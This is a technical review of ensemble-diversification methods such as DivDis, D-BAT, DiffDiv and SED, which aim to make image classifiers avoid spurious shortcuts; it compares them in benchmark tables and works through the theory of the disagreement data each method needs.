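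A DivDis head on Waterbirds may therefore only have to reweight features from pretraining, which would explain why Benoit and colleagues got a poor result without it. The digit-and-vehicle images are a harder test. When the digit and vehicle were completely correlated, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the vehicle accurately by retraining the last layer, although they could recover clothing paired with digits. The score above 75% on the digit-and-vehicle images is thus better evidence that DivDis can make the shared body learn something that ordinary training leaves out.

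Later work also reduced the labels needed for retraining. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes a version that retrains on examples where the network and an early-stopped copy disagree. It uses group labels only for tuning, and 1% of the usual number was enough. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) finds several perpendicular directions in a pretrained network's features that predict the training labels, then uses a small target dataset to fit a linear classifier to those directions.

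*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) kept DivDis's idea of choosing among heads but dropped the diversity penalty. It attached 100 heads to a language model that predicts which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, and relied on random differences between the heads. Each head's vote is weighted in proportion to e^(−errors), where "errors" is the number of mistakes the head makes on a few labelled examples, so each extra mistake divides the weight by about 2.7. On a benchmark of preferences, a small model's accuracy rose from 87.1% with equal weights to 88.5% with five examples from each dataset, and to 89.7% with ten. The original model with a single head had scored 88.4%, so most of the gain from five examples only recovered the accuracy lost by the equal-weight ensemble.

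On four other datasets with real changes between training and use, reweighting the heads did no better than weighting them equally. According to the 2024 paper, this was probably because no combination of the heads matched the new conditions.

### What the comparison with gradient penalties shows

Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty and tested it on the completely correlated Waterbirds. It scored 33.4%, no better than the ordinary ensemble's 34.8%. Both sets had only two models, however. Teney and colleagues had trained 8 to 96 models on the collages and reported that sets larger than 64 seemed to help, so the test does not show how the penalty would have done with a set that large. Unlike DivDis, the gradient penalty also did not use the unlabelled images.

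A faulty reimplementation is an unlikely explanation, because the same code worked on the four-block collages. The table shows the best model for each of the three harder blocks.

| Method | Models | Image size | House numbers | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, original results | 16 | 16 × 16 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Gradient penalty, Lee and colleagues' version | 16 | 16 × 16 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
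| Gradient penalty, models sharing a body | 16 | 16 × 16 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Gradient penalty, Lee and colleagues' version | 16 | 32 × 32 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| DivDis | 4 | 16 × 16 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| DivDis | 4 | 32 × 32 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

With 16 separate models, the new version matched or beat the original. Its performance fell to chance when the models shared a body or the images were larger. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure on larger images to the number of pixels, since the penalty compares gradients pixel by pixel. Waterbirds images are much larger still, so their size may have contributed to the 33.4%.

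DivDis did well on house numbers and clothing with only four heads, and it also worked on the larger images. It used unlabelled collages whose blocks varied independently, which is close to the ideal case for an independence penalty. Even so, it barely rose above chance on the CIFAR-10 block, the hardest feature, where Teney and colleagues' 96 models had reached 61.7% with the gradient penalty.

### Data with exceptions, and real changes of setting

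The standard training sets for Waterbirds and CelebA include some exceptions to the spurious correlation. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and the worst group is usually blond men, who make up 1% of the training photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy when developers tune each method's settings with group labels and when they tune them only by average accuracy. The figures for ordinary training and last-layer retraining come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

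| Method | Tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No group labels | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| JTT | Average accuracy | 62.5 | 40.6 |
| JTT | Group labels | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DivDis | Average accuracy | 81.0 | 55.0 |
| DivDis | Group labels | 85.6 | 55.0 |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Without group labels, DivDis clearly beat JTT on both datasets, but with them it had no advantage on Waterbirds and was 26 points behind JTT on CelebA. In a separate sweep on Waterbirds, the settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out training data were also close to the best for worst-group accuracy, so tuning may not need target labels.

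The reason may be that gender, though it can mislead a network about some people in CelebA, is not a second rule that fits the labels. Of the training photographs, 44% show women without blond hair, 14% blond women, 41% men without blond hair and 1% blond men. A head that answered "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right on only 14% + 41% = 55% of them. Lee and colleagues note that DivDis will not produce different heads when only one function fits the training data. If both heads predict hair colour well, their mutual information is high, so penalising it conflicts with fitting the training labels.

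On the chest X-rays from Lee and colleagues' opening example, DivDis slightly raised the AUC for detecting a collapsed lung among patients without a drain, from 0.717 to 0.737. Among patients with a drain, the AUC barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. The chosen head apparently relied a little less on the drain. To get this result, Lee and colleagues selected unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. A hospital could do this only if it already suspected the shortcut and could identify the drains.

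On Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, DivDis used about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones from outside the training hospitals. It scored 90.4% at the test hospital. Among five other methods that use unlabelled images, NoisyStudent scored highest at 86.7%, and the rest scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. The comparison does not include two heads trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from making the heads independent and how much came from using target labels to choose between them.

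## What decides success: tests of 2023–2024

D-BAT and DivDis worked in their designers' experiments, but those experiments differed in their unlabelled data, networks and numbers of models. Benoit and colleagues reran the published code of both methods and varied these factors one at a time. On artificial images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the disagreement data mixed the features in proportions that did not suit the method. On photographs, replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 points. Training more than two models brought no clear gain, although it had helped on the collages of Teney and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy, but no experiment has tested them separately.

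### The mix of features in the disagreement data

The spurious ratio r is the share of inputs on which the spurious rule and the true rule agree. Benoit and colleagues kept r at 1 in the training set and varied it in the disagreement data. At r = 0.5 the disagreement data are balanced, so the spurious rule is right on half the inputs. At r = 0 the spurious rule is always wrong, so the data reverse the correlation in the training set. In the two-bit example, with c as the true feature, balanced data contain all four inputs equally often, while reversed data contain only (0,1) and (1,0).

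If the first model predicts s, a second model that predicts c disagrees with it on every reversed input but on only half of the balanced ones. Reversed data therefore suit D-BAT, which rewards disagreement on every input, while balanced data suit DivDis, which rewards independence between the two models' predictions.

Proposition 1 in the same paper proves this for points in a square whose coordinates x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1. The true rule labels a point 1 if x₁ > 0 (a vertical boundary), and the spurious rule labels it 1 if x₂ < 0 (a horizontal boundary). The training points fill the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules agree. Every available model has a straight boundary through the centre, and the first model's boundary is always the horizontal one. To compare the two losses on equal terms, Benoit and colleagues also built DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that fixes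 the first model before training the second, as D-BAT does.

Reversed data fill the other two quarters of the square. There D-BAT finds the vertical line, because no other line both contradicts the first model everywhere and fits the training labels. DivDis-Seq finds the diagonal, which also fits the training labels but contradicts the first model on only half of the unlabelled points. When the data are balanced and fill the whole square, the vertical line contradicts the first model on half of them, so DivDis-Seq finds the true rule. For ratios from 0 to 0.5, the angle between its line and the horizontal is

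90° − arctan[(1 − 2r) / (1 − r)]

The table gives the second model according to the proof. The accuracies follow from the angles when test points are spread evenly over the square.

| Ratio of the disagreement data | DivDis-Seq: angle | DivDis-Seq: accuracy | D-BAT: second model | D-BAT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 75% | True rule | 100% |
| 0.25 | 56° | 83% | First model reversed | 50% |
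| 0.5 | 90° | 100% | First model reversed | 50% |

DivDis-Seq loses accuracy gradually as the ratio moves away from 0.5, while D-BAT fails as soon as the ratio rises above 0. D-BAT fails this suddenly only when unlabelled points cover the whole relevant region. In simulations with 5,000 unlabelled points, D-BAT's line also turned gradually.

*Agree to Disagree* had already reported the half of this result that favours D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues fixed a horizontal line as the first model, placed unlabelled points only in the two new quarters, and measured every candidate for the second model. Maximum disagreement selected the vertical line, while minimum mutual information selected the diagonal. They concluded that mutual information was "theoretically the wrong measure to use". Proposition 1 shows that this holds for reversed data but not for balanced data.

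### When disagreement conflicts with the training labels

According to Proposition 1, when D-BAT is given balanced data, its second model gets every training point wrong. This is odd, because D-BAT's loss also includes the cross-entropy on those points. In their proof, Benoit and colleagues assume that models output only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The agreement loss is then infinite on any unlabelled point where the two models agree, whatever the penalty strength α. Since balanced data include points from the training quarters, Benoit and colleagues conclude that the second model must give the opposite answer to the first on those points too. But under the same assumption, each wrong answer on a training point gives an infinite cross-entropy, and they do not explain why avoiding the agreement loss should take priority. They add that with ordinary probabilities the result requires a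 large enough α.

The two-bit example shows how large α has to be. Suppose the first model is certain of s, and let q be the probability that the second model gives to the training label on (0,0) and (1,1). If a share r of the disagreement data consists of these two inputs, the part of the loss that depends on q is

−log q − αr · log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 1/(1 + αr), so the second model keeps the training labels if αr is below 1 and reverses them if αr is above 1. On (0,1) and (1,0), only the penalty applies, so the model contradicts s whatever the value of αr. When αr is below 1, the model therefore learns to answer c, even if the data are balanced.

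In their main image experiments, Benoit and colleagues set α to 5, which puts the threshold at a ratio of 0.2. On balanced data, q would be 0.29, so the second model would get the training labels wrong. Pagliardini and colleagues never set α above 1 in their experiments. At α = 1 and a ratio of 0.5, q is 0.67, and the model still gets the training labels right. This helps explain how D-BAT reached 73.3% on images joining a digit to a car or truck, even though the digit and the vehicle matched in about half of its disagreement images. The calculation assumes that the network gives the same output for a training image and a disagreement image if they have the same features. A large network could avoid the conflict by memorising its training images.

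But the choice of α does not explain the whole effect. When Benoit and colleagues tuned α separately for each ratio, using labelled balanced images, D-BAT still did best on reversed data and DivDis on balanced data. Larger values of α generally improved accuracy. The two sets of results are compatible because D-BAT can work on balanced data and still do much better on reversed data.

### How much the ratio matters on images

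On the digit-and-vehicle images, both methods scored up to 30 points lower at other ratios than at their best one. Benoit and colleagues used the same small convolutional network for both methods and tested them on unseen, balanced images. The pattern was the same when they joined the digits to clothing. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell towards chance, because the disagreement data then contained almost no images that could be used to distinguish the two features.

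The effect was much smaller on a version of the CelebA photographs in which hair colour and gender always matched in training. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Ratio of the disagreement data | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Each method again did best at its predicted ratio, but switching between ratios of 0 and 0.5 lowered its score by less than two points. DivDis-Seq also matched D-BAT on reversed data, even though such data should favour D-BAT. Both methods lost about ten points or more at a ratio of 1. For these photographs, having some new combinations in the disagreement data seems to matter more than having them in the ideal proportion.

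Users would struggle to obtain a particular ratio, because computing it requires the true labels of the disagreement data. Unlabelled data from a new setting will rarely have a ratio of 0, because the spurious feature would have to be wrong on every input. A ratio near 0.5, which favours DivDis, is more plausible, for instance if birds appear equally often on land and water. The ratio is undefined for disagreement images from other classes, such as the frogs and cats in one of the D-BAT experiments, because neither training label applies to them.

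### Why diversity alone guarantees nothing

The spurious ratio describes only one spurious rule, but a flexible network can fit the training data in many other ways. If it can assign any labels to unfamiliar inputs, there are 2²⁰ (over a million) ways to label just 20 of them with two classes. A set of models could therefore differ widely without including one that comes close to the correct labels.

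In Proposition 2, Benoit and colleagues show how badly this can go. For N unfamiliar inputs and two classes, there are 2N − 1 rules that satisfy two conditions:

- any two of the rules agree on at most half of the inputs
- none of the rules is right on more than half of the inputs

The smallest case has two inputs, whose true labels are (0,0). The three rules are as follows.

| Rule's labels | Accuracy | Agreement with (1,0) | Agreement with (0,1) | Agreement with (1,1) |
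|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 50% | – | 0% | 50% |
| (0,1) | 50% | 0% | – | 50% |
| (1,1) | 0% | 50% | 50% | – |

These are all the possible labellings except the correct one. The same thing can happen in the two-bit example, where the unfamiliar inputs are (0,1) and (1,0) and the correct answers under c are 0 and 1. The other three rules that fit the training data are "answer s", "answer 1 only if both bits are 1" and "answer 1 if either bit is 1". Any two of these rules agree on at most one unfamiliar input, and each gets at least one wrong. Three models could therefore learn these three rules and be as diverse as the condition requires, without any of them learning "answer c".

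For more inputs, the proof uses a Hadamard code, a list of 2N strings of N bits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Such a code can be built by repeated doubling, starting with the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 for N = 2. Each string gives two strings for N = 4, one by repeating it and one by adding a copy with its bits flipped, so 01 gives 0101 and 0110. Any two of the resulting eight strings differ in at least two positions. Repeating the step gives codes for N = 8, 16 and so on.

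Each string can stand for one model's answers to N inputs. Flipping the same positions in every string can make one string match the true labels without changing the number of differences between any two strings. Removing that string leaves 2N − 1 models. Each is wrong on at least half of the inputs, because its string differs from the removed one in at least half of the positions. For 1,024 inputs, this gives 2,047 diverse models, each with an accuracy of at most 50%.

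The proposition shows that such sets exist, but not that training would find them. Real networks are biased toward some rules, and this bias could lead them to the right one or away from it. To see which rules the networks found, Benoit and colleagues used the agreement score. They labelled a dataset with a model's predictions, trained two new networks on those labels from different random seeds, and measured how often the new networks agreed on unseen inputs. A high score means that networks of this type learn the labelling consistently.

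They tried this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with balanced disagreement data, using networks without pretraining. The true labels scored 0.83, and a rule with random labels on the unfamiliar images scored 0.63. The D-BAT and DivDis models scored 0.82 and 0.81, so the rules they had learned were far from random and easy for the network to learn. But the models were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, so these rules were mostly not the intended one.

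### Architecture and pretraining

If a penalty for similarity leaves many rules open, success depends on whether the network tends to learn the right one. Benoit and colleagues therefore tested both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. They used the household objects of Office-Home and the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background match in every training image. The table shows six of the combinations, with average accuracy for Office-Home and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds. All pretraining used ImageNet. MoCo-v2, Dino and MAE are ways of pretraining without labels, and the D-BAT columns give the second model's score.

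| Network and pretraining | Office-Home: ordinary | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| Vision transformer, Dino | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
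| Vision transformer, MAE | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| Vision transformer, with labels | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |

For each method and dataset, the best network beat the second-best by 10 to 21 points. The transformer pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home, but the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels beat it on Waterbirds. Accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of these results. The MAE transformer was the most accurate of the pretrained networks on ImageNet, but it was well behind the best network in all four comparisons.

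The diversity penalty helped much less on Office-Home than on Waterbirds. On Office-Home, changing the network moved accuracy by up to 70 points, while D-BAT added at most about six to ordinary training with the same network, and DivDis usually did worse than ordinary training. The Office-Home training set has no single shortcut that always matches the label, so the penalty may have little to correct. On Waterbirds, neither pretraining nor the penalty was enough alone, but D-BAT and DivDis raised the score of the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels from 30.1% to 67.7% and 70.5%, respectively.

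Some of the low scores may be due to tuning. Benoit and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate for every network, and they switched off the image augmentation that DivDis normally uses, to make the comparison with D-BAT fair. The scores also vary a lot between runs, so the exact order of the mid-ranked networks is unreliable. DivDis with MoCo-v2, for example, averaged 49.4% on Waterbirds with a standard deviation of 10.3 points over three runs. The gap between networks with and without pretraining is too large to dismiss as a result of tuning or variation between runs.

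A separate test on Waterbirds isolated the effect of pretraining. Using a pretrained ResNet-50 raised D-BAT's worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% and improved DivDis even more. The agreement scores hardly changed, at 0.86 with pretraining and about 0.9 without. Pretraining thus changed which orderly rules the networks found, without making the rules more orderly.

### Making one network succeed and another fail

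Which network is best also depends on the disagreement data. The spurious ratio is defined relative to a particular spurious rule, and two architectures trained on the same images may learn different rules. The same unlabelled images can therefore be reversed for one network and balanced for the other.

Benoit and colleagues designed an experiment with D-BAT to show this. The task was to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. They compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, with a ResNet-18, whose architecture does. For each network, they used a labelling of the images that it learned more readily than the true one, based on earlier work that searches for such labellings. The training set contained only the roughly 12,000 images on which both labellings matched the true labels. Ordinary training should therefore lead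 each network to learn its own easier labelling.

They then chose about 24,000 disagreement images in two ways, without changing the training set. The table shows D-BAT's accuracy on held-out images with the same mix as the disagreement data.

| Disagreement data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's rule always wrong, ResNet's rule right half the time | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| MLP's rule right half the time, ResNet's rule always wrong | 55.4 | 77.0 |

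Each network did well when the rule it tended to learn was always wrong, and scored close to chance when that rule was right half the time. Changing only the unlabelled images reversed which network did better. As the mix of unlabelled images changed in small steps, one network's accuracy fell steadily while the other's rose.

The high scores are less informative than the swap. In the favourable cases, the network's preferred rule is also wrong on every test image, so reversing that rule would give perfect accuracy. A second model could score well without learning the true classes by memorising the training images and contradicting the first model on all other images. The balanced test sets of digit-and-vehicle images do not have this problem.

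The effect was weaker for a vision transformer and a ResNet-18. The transformer scored 76.4% on data chosen to suit it and 68.1% on data chosen to suit the ResNet. The ResNet scored 58.1% and 79.0%, respectively, on the same two datasets. These datasets were also deliberately constructed, which Benoit and colleagues compare to an attack on the architecture. The results show that the dependence can be severe, but not how often it would be in practice. DivDis probably has a similar weakness, but its simultaneous training makes a targeted experiment harder to design, and Benoit and colleagues did not attempt one.

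### How many models to train

Training more models might make up for a poor choice of network or data, since a larger set is more likely to include a model that uses the right rule. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the second-best network for each method and dataset. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each set, again using worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds.

| Dataset and method | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
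|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

D-BAT's scores cannot fall as models are added, because each new model leaves the earlier ones unchanged. On Waterbirds, the third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%, so they did not improve on the second model's 57.1%. DivDis can get worse with more heads, because all the heads train together on one shared body. Accuracy dropped when Benoit and colleagues increased the number of heads to 64, using the ResNet-50 that had done best on Waterbirds. They did not try 64 models with D-BAT because each one is a complete network, and training that many would have taken too much compute.

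On the four-block collages, by contrast, the best accuracy on the clothing and CIFAR-10 blocks kept rising as Teney and colleagues increased the number of models from 8 to 96. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results.

**The number of features.** Each collage has four blocks that predict the label equally well, and the reported score is for the best model on each block. Two models that each specialise in one block would leave two blocks uncovered. Waterbirds was built around two features, the bird and its background, so two models may be enough. But the second models in the table were far from perfect, so a third could in principle have done better.

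The penalties differ in how many models they leave room for. Many gradients can be perpendicular to one another, and Teney and colleagues later estimated about 24 on the collages. With two classes, a third D-BAT model cannot disagree with both of two models that already disagree with each other. DivDis has a similar limit in the two-bit example. On balanced data, the only rules independent of both "answer c" and "answer s" are "answer 1 if the bits differ" and its opposite, and each gets one of the two training inputs wrong. A third head therefore has to violate either the penalty or the training labels. Lack of room cannot be the full explanation, because D-BAT gained only 0.7 points on Office-Home, where 65 classes allow plenty of further disagreement.

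Benoit and colleagues suspect that DivDis fails with many heads because its penalty averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads add very little to the loss. They suggest penalising only the most similar pair, but they report no test of this. Their explanation would not account for D-BAT, which also stopped improving with just three models.

**Shared or separate networks.** The collage models were small and shared no layers, while DivDis heads are linear classifiers on one shared body. Sharing can do harm: when Lee and colleagues made 16 gradient-penalised models share a body, the models' accuracy on the collages fell to chance. But D-BAT trains separate networks and still gained little from adding a third, fourth or fifth.

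The D-BAT tests used sets of at most five models, while the published collage results with the gradient penalty used sets of at least eight. D-BAT might improve with larger sets, but its later models scored progressively lower on Waterbirds, which gives little reason to expect this.

The most direct test would run D-BAT and DivDis on the collages with 2, 8, 32 and 96 models, since Lee and colleagues used only four DivDis heads there. Another useful test would train a large set of gradient-penalised models with the same pretrained network and data as the other two methods. Without these comparisons, the flat results are good evidence against adding a few more D-BAT or DivDis models on these two photograph datasets, but weak evidence about large sets trained with other penalties.

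## Choosing where models should disagree, 2023–2025

Benoit and colleagues showed that D-BAT and DivDis need a set of unlabelled images in which roughly the right proportion break the training correlation. A user can rarely check that proportion without labels. Three later methods are meant to work without such a dataset. DiffDiv generates the images on which the models disagree, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) finds them in the training set, and ACE makes the models disagree on only an assumed share of the unlabelled inputs. DiffDiv turned at most 23% of the models in an ensemble away from the shortcut. SED improved ensembles on ImageNet but not their best members. ACE worked best when the assumed share was close to, but not above, the true share. A paper from December 2025 addresses a separate problem, a flaw in the disagreement losses that appears with more than two classes.

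### Generating the missing combinations

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, proposed DiffDiv, which takes its disagreement images from a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise. During training, it receives a noisy version of each image x,

z = a·x + b·ε

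where ε is random noise and a falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level rises. The network estimates the original image, x̂, and training minimises

(1 + a²/b²) · ‖x − x̂‖²

To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps, 250 in these experiments.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of three small image sets in which several features were fully correlated with the label. The first set had 34,998 images of coloured shapes, and the correlated features were colour, orientation, size and shape. The second had 1,634 faces from UTKFace, with ethnicity, gender and age correlated, and the third had 2,914 faces from CelebA, with pale skin and an oval face correlated. The diffusion models still produced combinations absent from training, such as female children.

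This happened only at some stages of training. To count the new combinations among the coloured shapes, Scimeca and colleagues used a nearly perfect classifier trained on every combination, and they distinguished three stages:

- **Burn-in:** many samples show new combinations, but the images do not yet look like the training data.
- **Originative:** the images look realistic, and some still show new combinations.
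- **Exact:** the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly, and the new combinations disappear.

Scimeca and colleagues do not derive this pattern, but they cite earlier evidence that diffusion models represent features such as colour and shape separately. This suggests that a partly trained model may have learned which colours and shapes exist before it learns that each colour occurs with only one shape. In the two-bit example, a generator that sets each bit to 1 half the time, but has not learned that the bits match, produces all four inputs equally often, so its images have a spurious ratio of 0.5. As it learns the link, the ratio rises towards 1 and the images become useless for making models disagree. The training loss provides no basis for stopping earlier, because it measures only fidelity to the training images.

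The user must therefore choose when to stop training. Scimeca and colleagues stopped their main experiments after 100 passes through the coloured shapes, 800 through UTKFace and 1,200 through CelebA, because ensembles trained on the resulting samples gave diverse predictions. They suggest stopping at the stage where diversity rises most while accuracy on ordinary images falls least. This rule does not require counting new combinations. Diversity was similar over broad ranges of training time.

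### Generated images against collected ones

Scimeca and colleagues then trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks to fit the correlated training images and to differ on 3,000 generated ones. They tried five diversity penalties. One used mutual information, as DivDis did. Two rewarded distance from the ensemble's average prediction, much like the penalties of the 1990s, but on images where the models do not have to agree. The other two rewarded differences between pairs of models, using either cross-entropy or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

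The researchers tested each network on several sets of images, in each of which only one feature matched the label. They counted a network as relying mainly on the feature whose set it scored highest on. Without a penalty, all 100 networks relied mainly on colour, ethnicity or pale skin. The table shows the percentage of networks that relied mainly on another feature when the researchers used either collected images with new combinations of features or generated images.

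| Penalty | Shapes: collected | Shapes: generated | UTKFace: collected | UTKFace: generated | CelebA: collected | CelebA: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 4 | 29 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 9 | 11 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Distance from average | 9 | 11 | 38 | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| Squared distance from average | 16 | 7 | 37 | 17 | 12 | 9 |

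On the shapes, generated images did about as well as collected ones. On UTKFace they did clearly worse with every penalty, although the ensembles' prediction diversity was almost always within 5% of that with collected images. Ensembles with similar diversity scores can therefore differ greatly in how many of their models stop relying on the shortcut.

The percentages also do not measure how well the networks learned the other features. A network counts as relying on age if age is its best feature, even if its accuracy on age is barely better than guessing. Across the penalties and datasets, ensemble accuracy on the features other than the shortcut rose by only 0.5 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Accuracy on ordinary images fell considerably. With the distance penalty and generated images, it dropped from 100% to 78.4% on the shapes, from 92.0% to 81.6% on UTKFace and from 85.7% to 65.9%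 on CelebA, where guessing gives 50%.

More disagreement images may help in some cases. When Scimeca and colleagues used as many collected images as training images on UTKFace, the share of networks that avoided the shortcut under the mutual-information penalty rose from 6% to 24%. The earlier version of the work, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), also reports a strong improvement on UTKFace, but mainly with the cross-entropy penalty, where the share reached about 39%, so the finding about which penalty works best is evidently not stable.

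DiffDiv uses a generator instead of a collected dataset. It assumes that the generator separates the relevant features and that the user can stop training it before it learns how those features are paired. Scimeca and colleagues set the strength of each penalty using images with new combinations of features, so their experiments did not fully test whether the method works without collected images. The generated images may also carry traces that distinguish them from real photographs, and a network could satisfy the penalty by recognising those traces. The same shortcut can defeat D-BAT.

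### Disagreeing on hard training examples

For a dataset like ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it is hard even to say which unlabelled images would break the relevant correlations. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore use the training set itself. Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's agreement loss to every training example but gives more weight to the ones that the ensemble finds hard. The weight of an example is

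w = (ensemble's loss on the example) / (average ensemble loss in the batch)²

and the total loss is

cross-entropy of each model + λ · average of w · (agreement loss of a pair of models)

Suppose a batch has four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.3, so the three easy examples each get a weight of about 1.1 and the hard one gets 10. The square in the formula also makes the penalty grow during training. An untrained network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9 on every example, so every weight is about 0.14. The models therefore learn the labels before the penalty becomes strong. Rubinstein and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they compute gradients, so the models cannot lower the penalty by changing the weights.

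SED depends on exceptions in the training data to separate features. In the two-bit example with a spurious ratio of 0.95, two models that both answer s get (0,1) and (1,0) wrong, so these inputs receive the largest weights. The penalty then favors a pair in which one model switches to c, while the cross-entropy pushes both models to get the exceptions right. Under complete correlation there are no exceptions, and if the models disagree on (0,0) or (1,1), one of them must be wrong. SED should therefore not be expected to work on data like the collages.

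A small test on Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images are exceptions, fits this account. Rubinstein and colleagues trained four models with each method. The best SED model reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training, 78.3% for D-BAT's loss and 87.2% for DivDis. When they averaged the four models' predictions, SED reached 80.6%, and D-BAT's loss and DivDis both reached 78.3%. D-BAT's loss and DivDis made models disagree on the validation images, whereas SED used only the training images.

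### Results on ImageNet

For the large experiments, Rubinstein and colleagues trained the last two layers of a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. They tested the ensembles on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a standard network misclassifies them, and on ImageNet-R, which shows objects in paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The ensembles that used D-BAT's loss or DivDis were trained to disagree on unlabelled images from ImageNet-R. The table gives accuracy for ensembles of five models.

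| Method | Best model: ImageNet-A | Best model: ImageNet-R | Ensemble: ImageNet-A | Ensemble: ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 37.9 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| Different training settings | 38.5 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 |
| DivDis | 35.8 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| D-BAT's loss | 36.6 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 45.2 |
| SED | 38.3 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 |

SED raised the ensemble's accuracy by two or three percentage points, but its best model was no better than the best of five models trained with different settings, such as learning rates. The results therefore give no sign that any single SED model had learned to use a feature that ordinarily trained models do not use. With 50 models, the SED ensemble reached 50.6% on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 42.5% and 48.5% for 50 models trained with different settings, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was about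 two points lower.

Rubinstein and colleagues found that DivDis and the D-BAT loss both did worse than ordinary ensembles, even on the images used to make the models disagree. The comparison is not entirely fair to D-BAT, because they trained all the models at once on a frozen feature extractor, whereas the original method trains complete networks one after another.

Two further tests cast doubt on the role of the hard examples. To save computation, SED normally compares only one random pair of models in each batch. When Rubinstein and colleagues compared all five models in every batch, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.6% on ImageNet-A and from 48.1% to 44.9% on ImageNet-R, which is below the ordinary ensemble. They had also noticed that choosing models at random sometimes produces diversity even without a penalty. The weights alone therefore do not explain the gain in the table,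 which also depends on the random pairing.

The other test replaced the changing weights with a fixed list of 18,002 photographs on which a pretrained network was less than 20% confident. Accuracy hardly changed. With a smaller network, a ResNet-18 with only its last layer trained, SED and an ordinary ensemble both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

SED's results are more consistent as a warning system for images unlike the training data. Rubinstein and colleagues measured disagreement with the predictive diversity score,

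PDS = (1/C) · Σ (highest probability that any model gives to class c), summed over all C classes

The sum is 1 if five confident models all predict "zebra" and 5 if each predicts a different class. The usual approach of averaging the models' probabilities first loses part of this information.

The table gives each score's AUC for separating ordinary ImageNet photographs from four kinds of unfamiliar image.

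| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble, average confidence | Best result without SED | SED with PDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly corrupted photographs | 0.619 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Severely corrupted photographs | 0.835 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.958 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| Other objects (OpenImages) | 0.911 | 0.939 | 0.941 |

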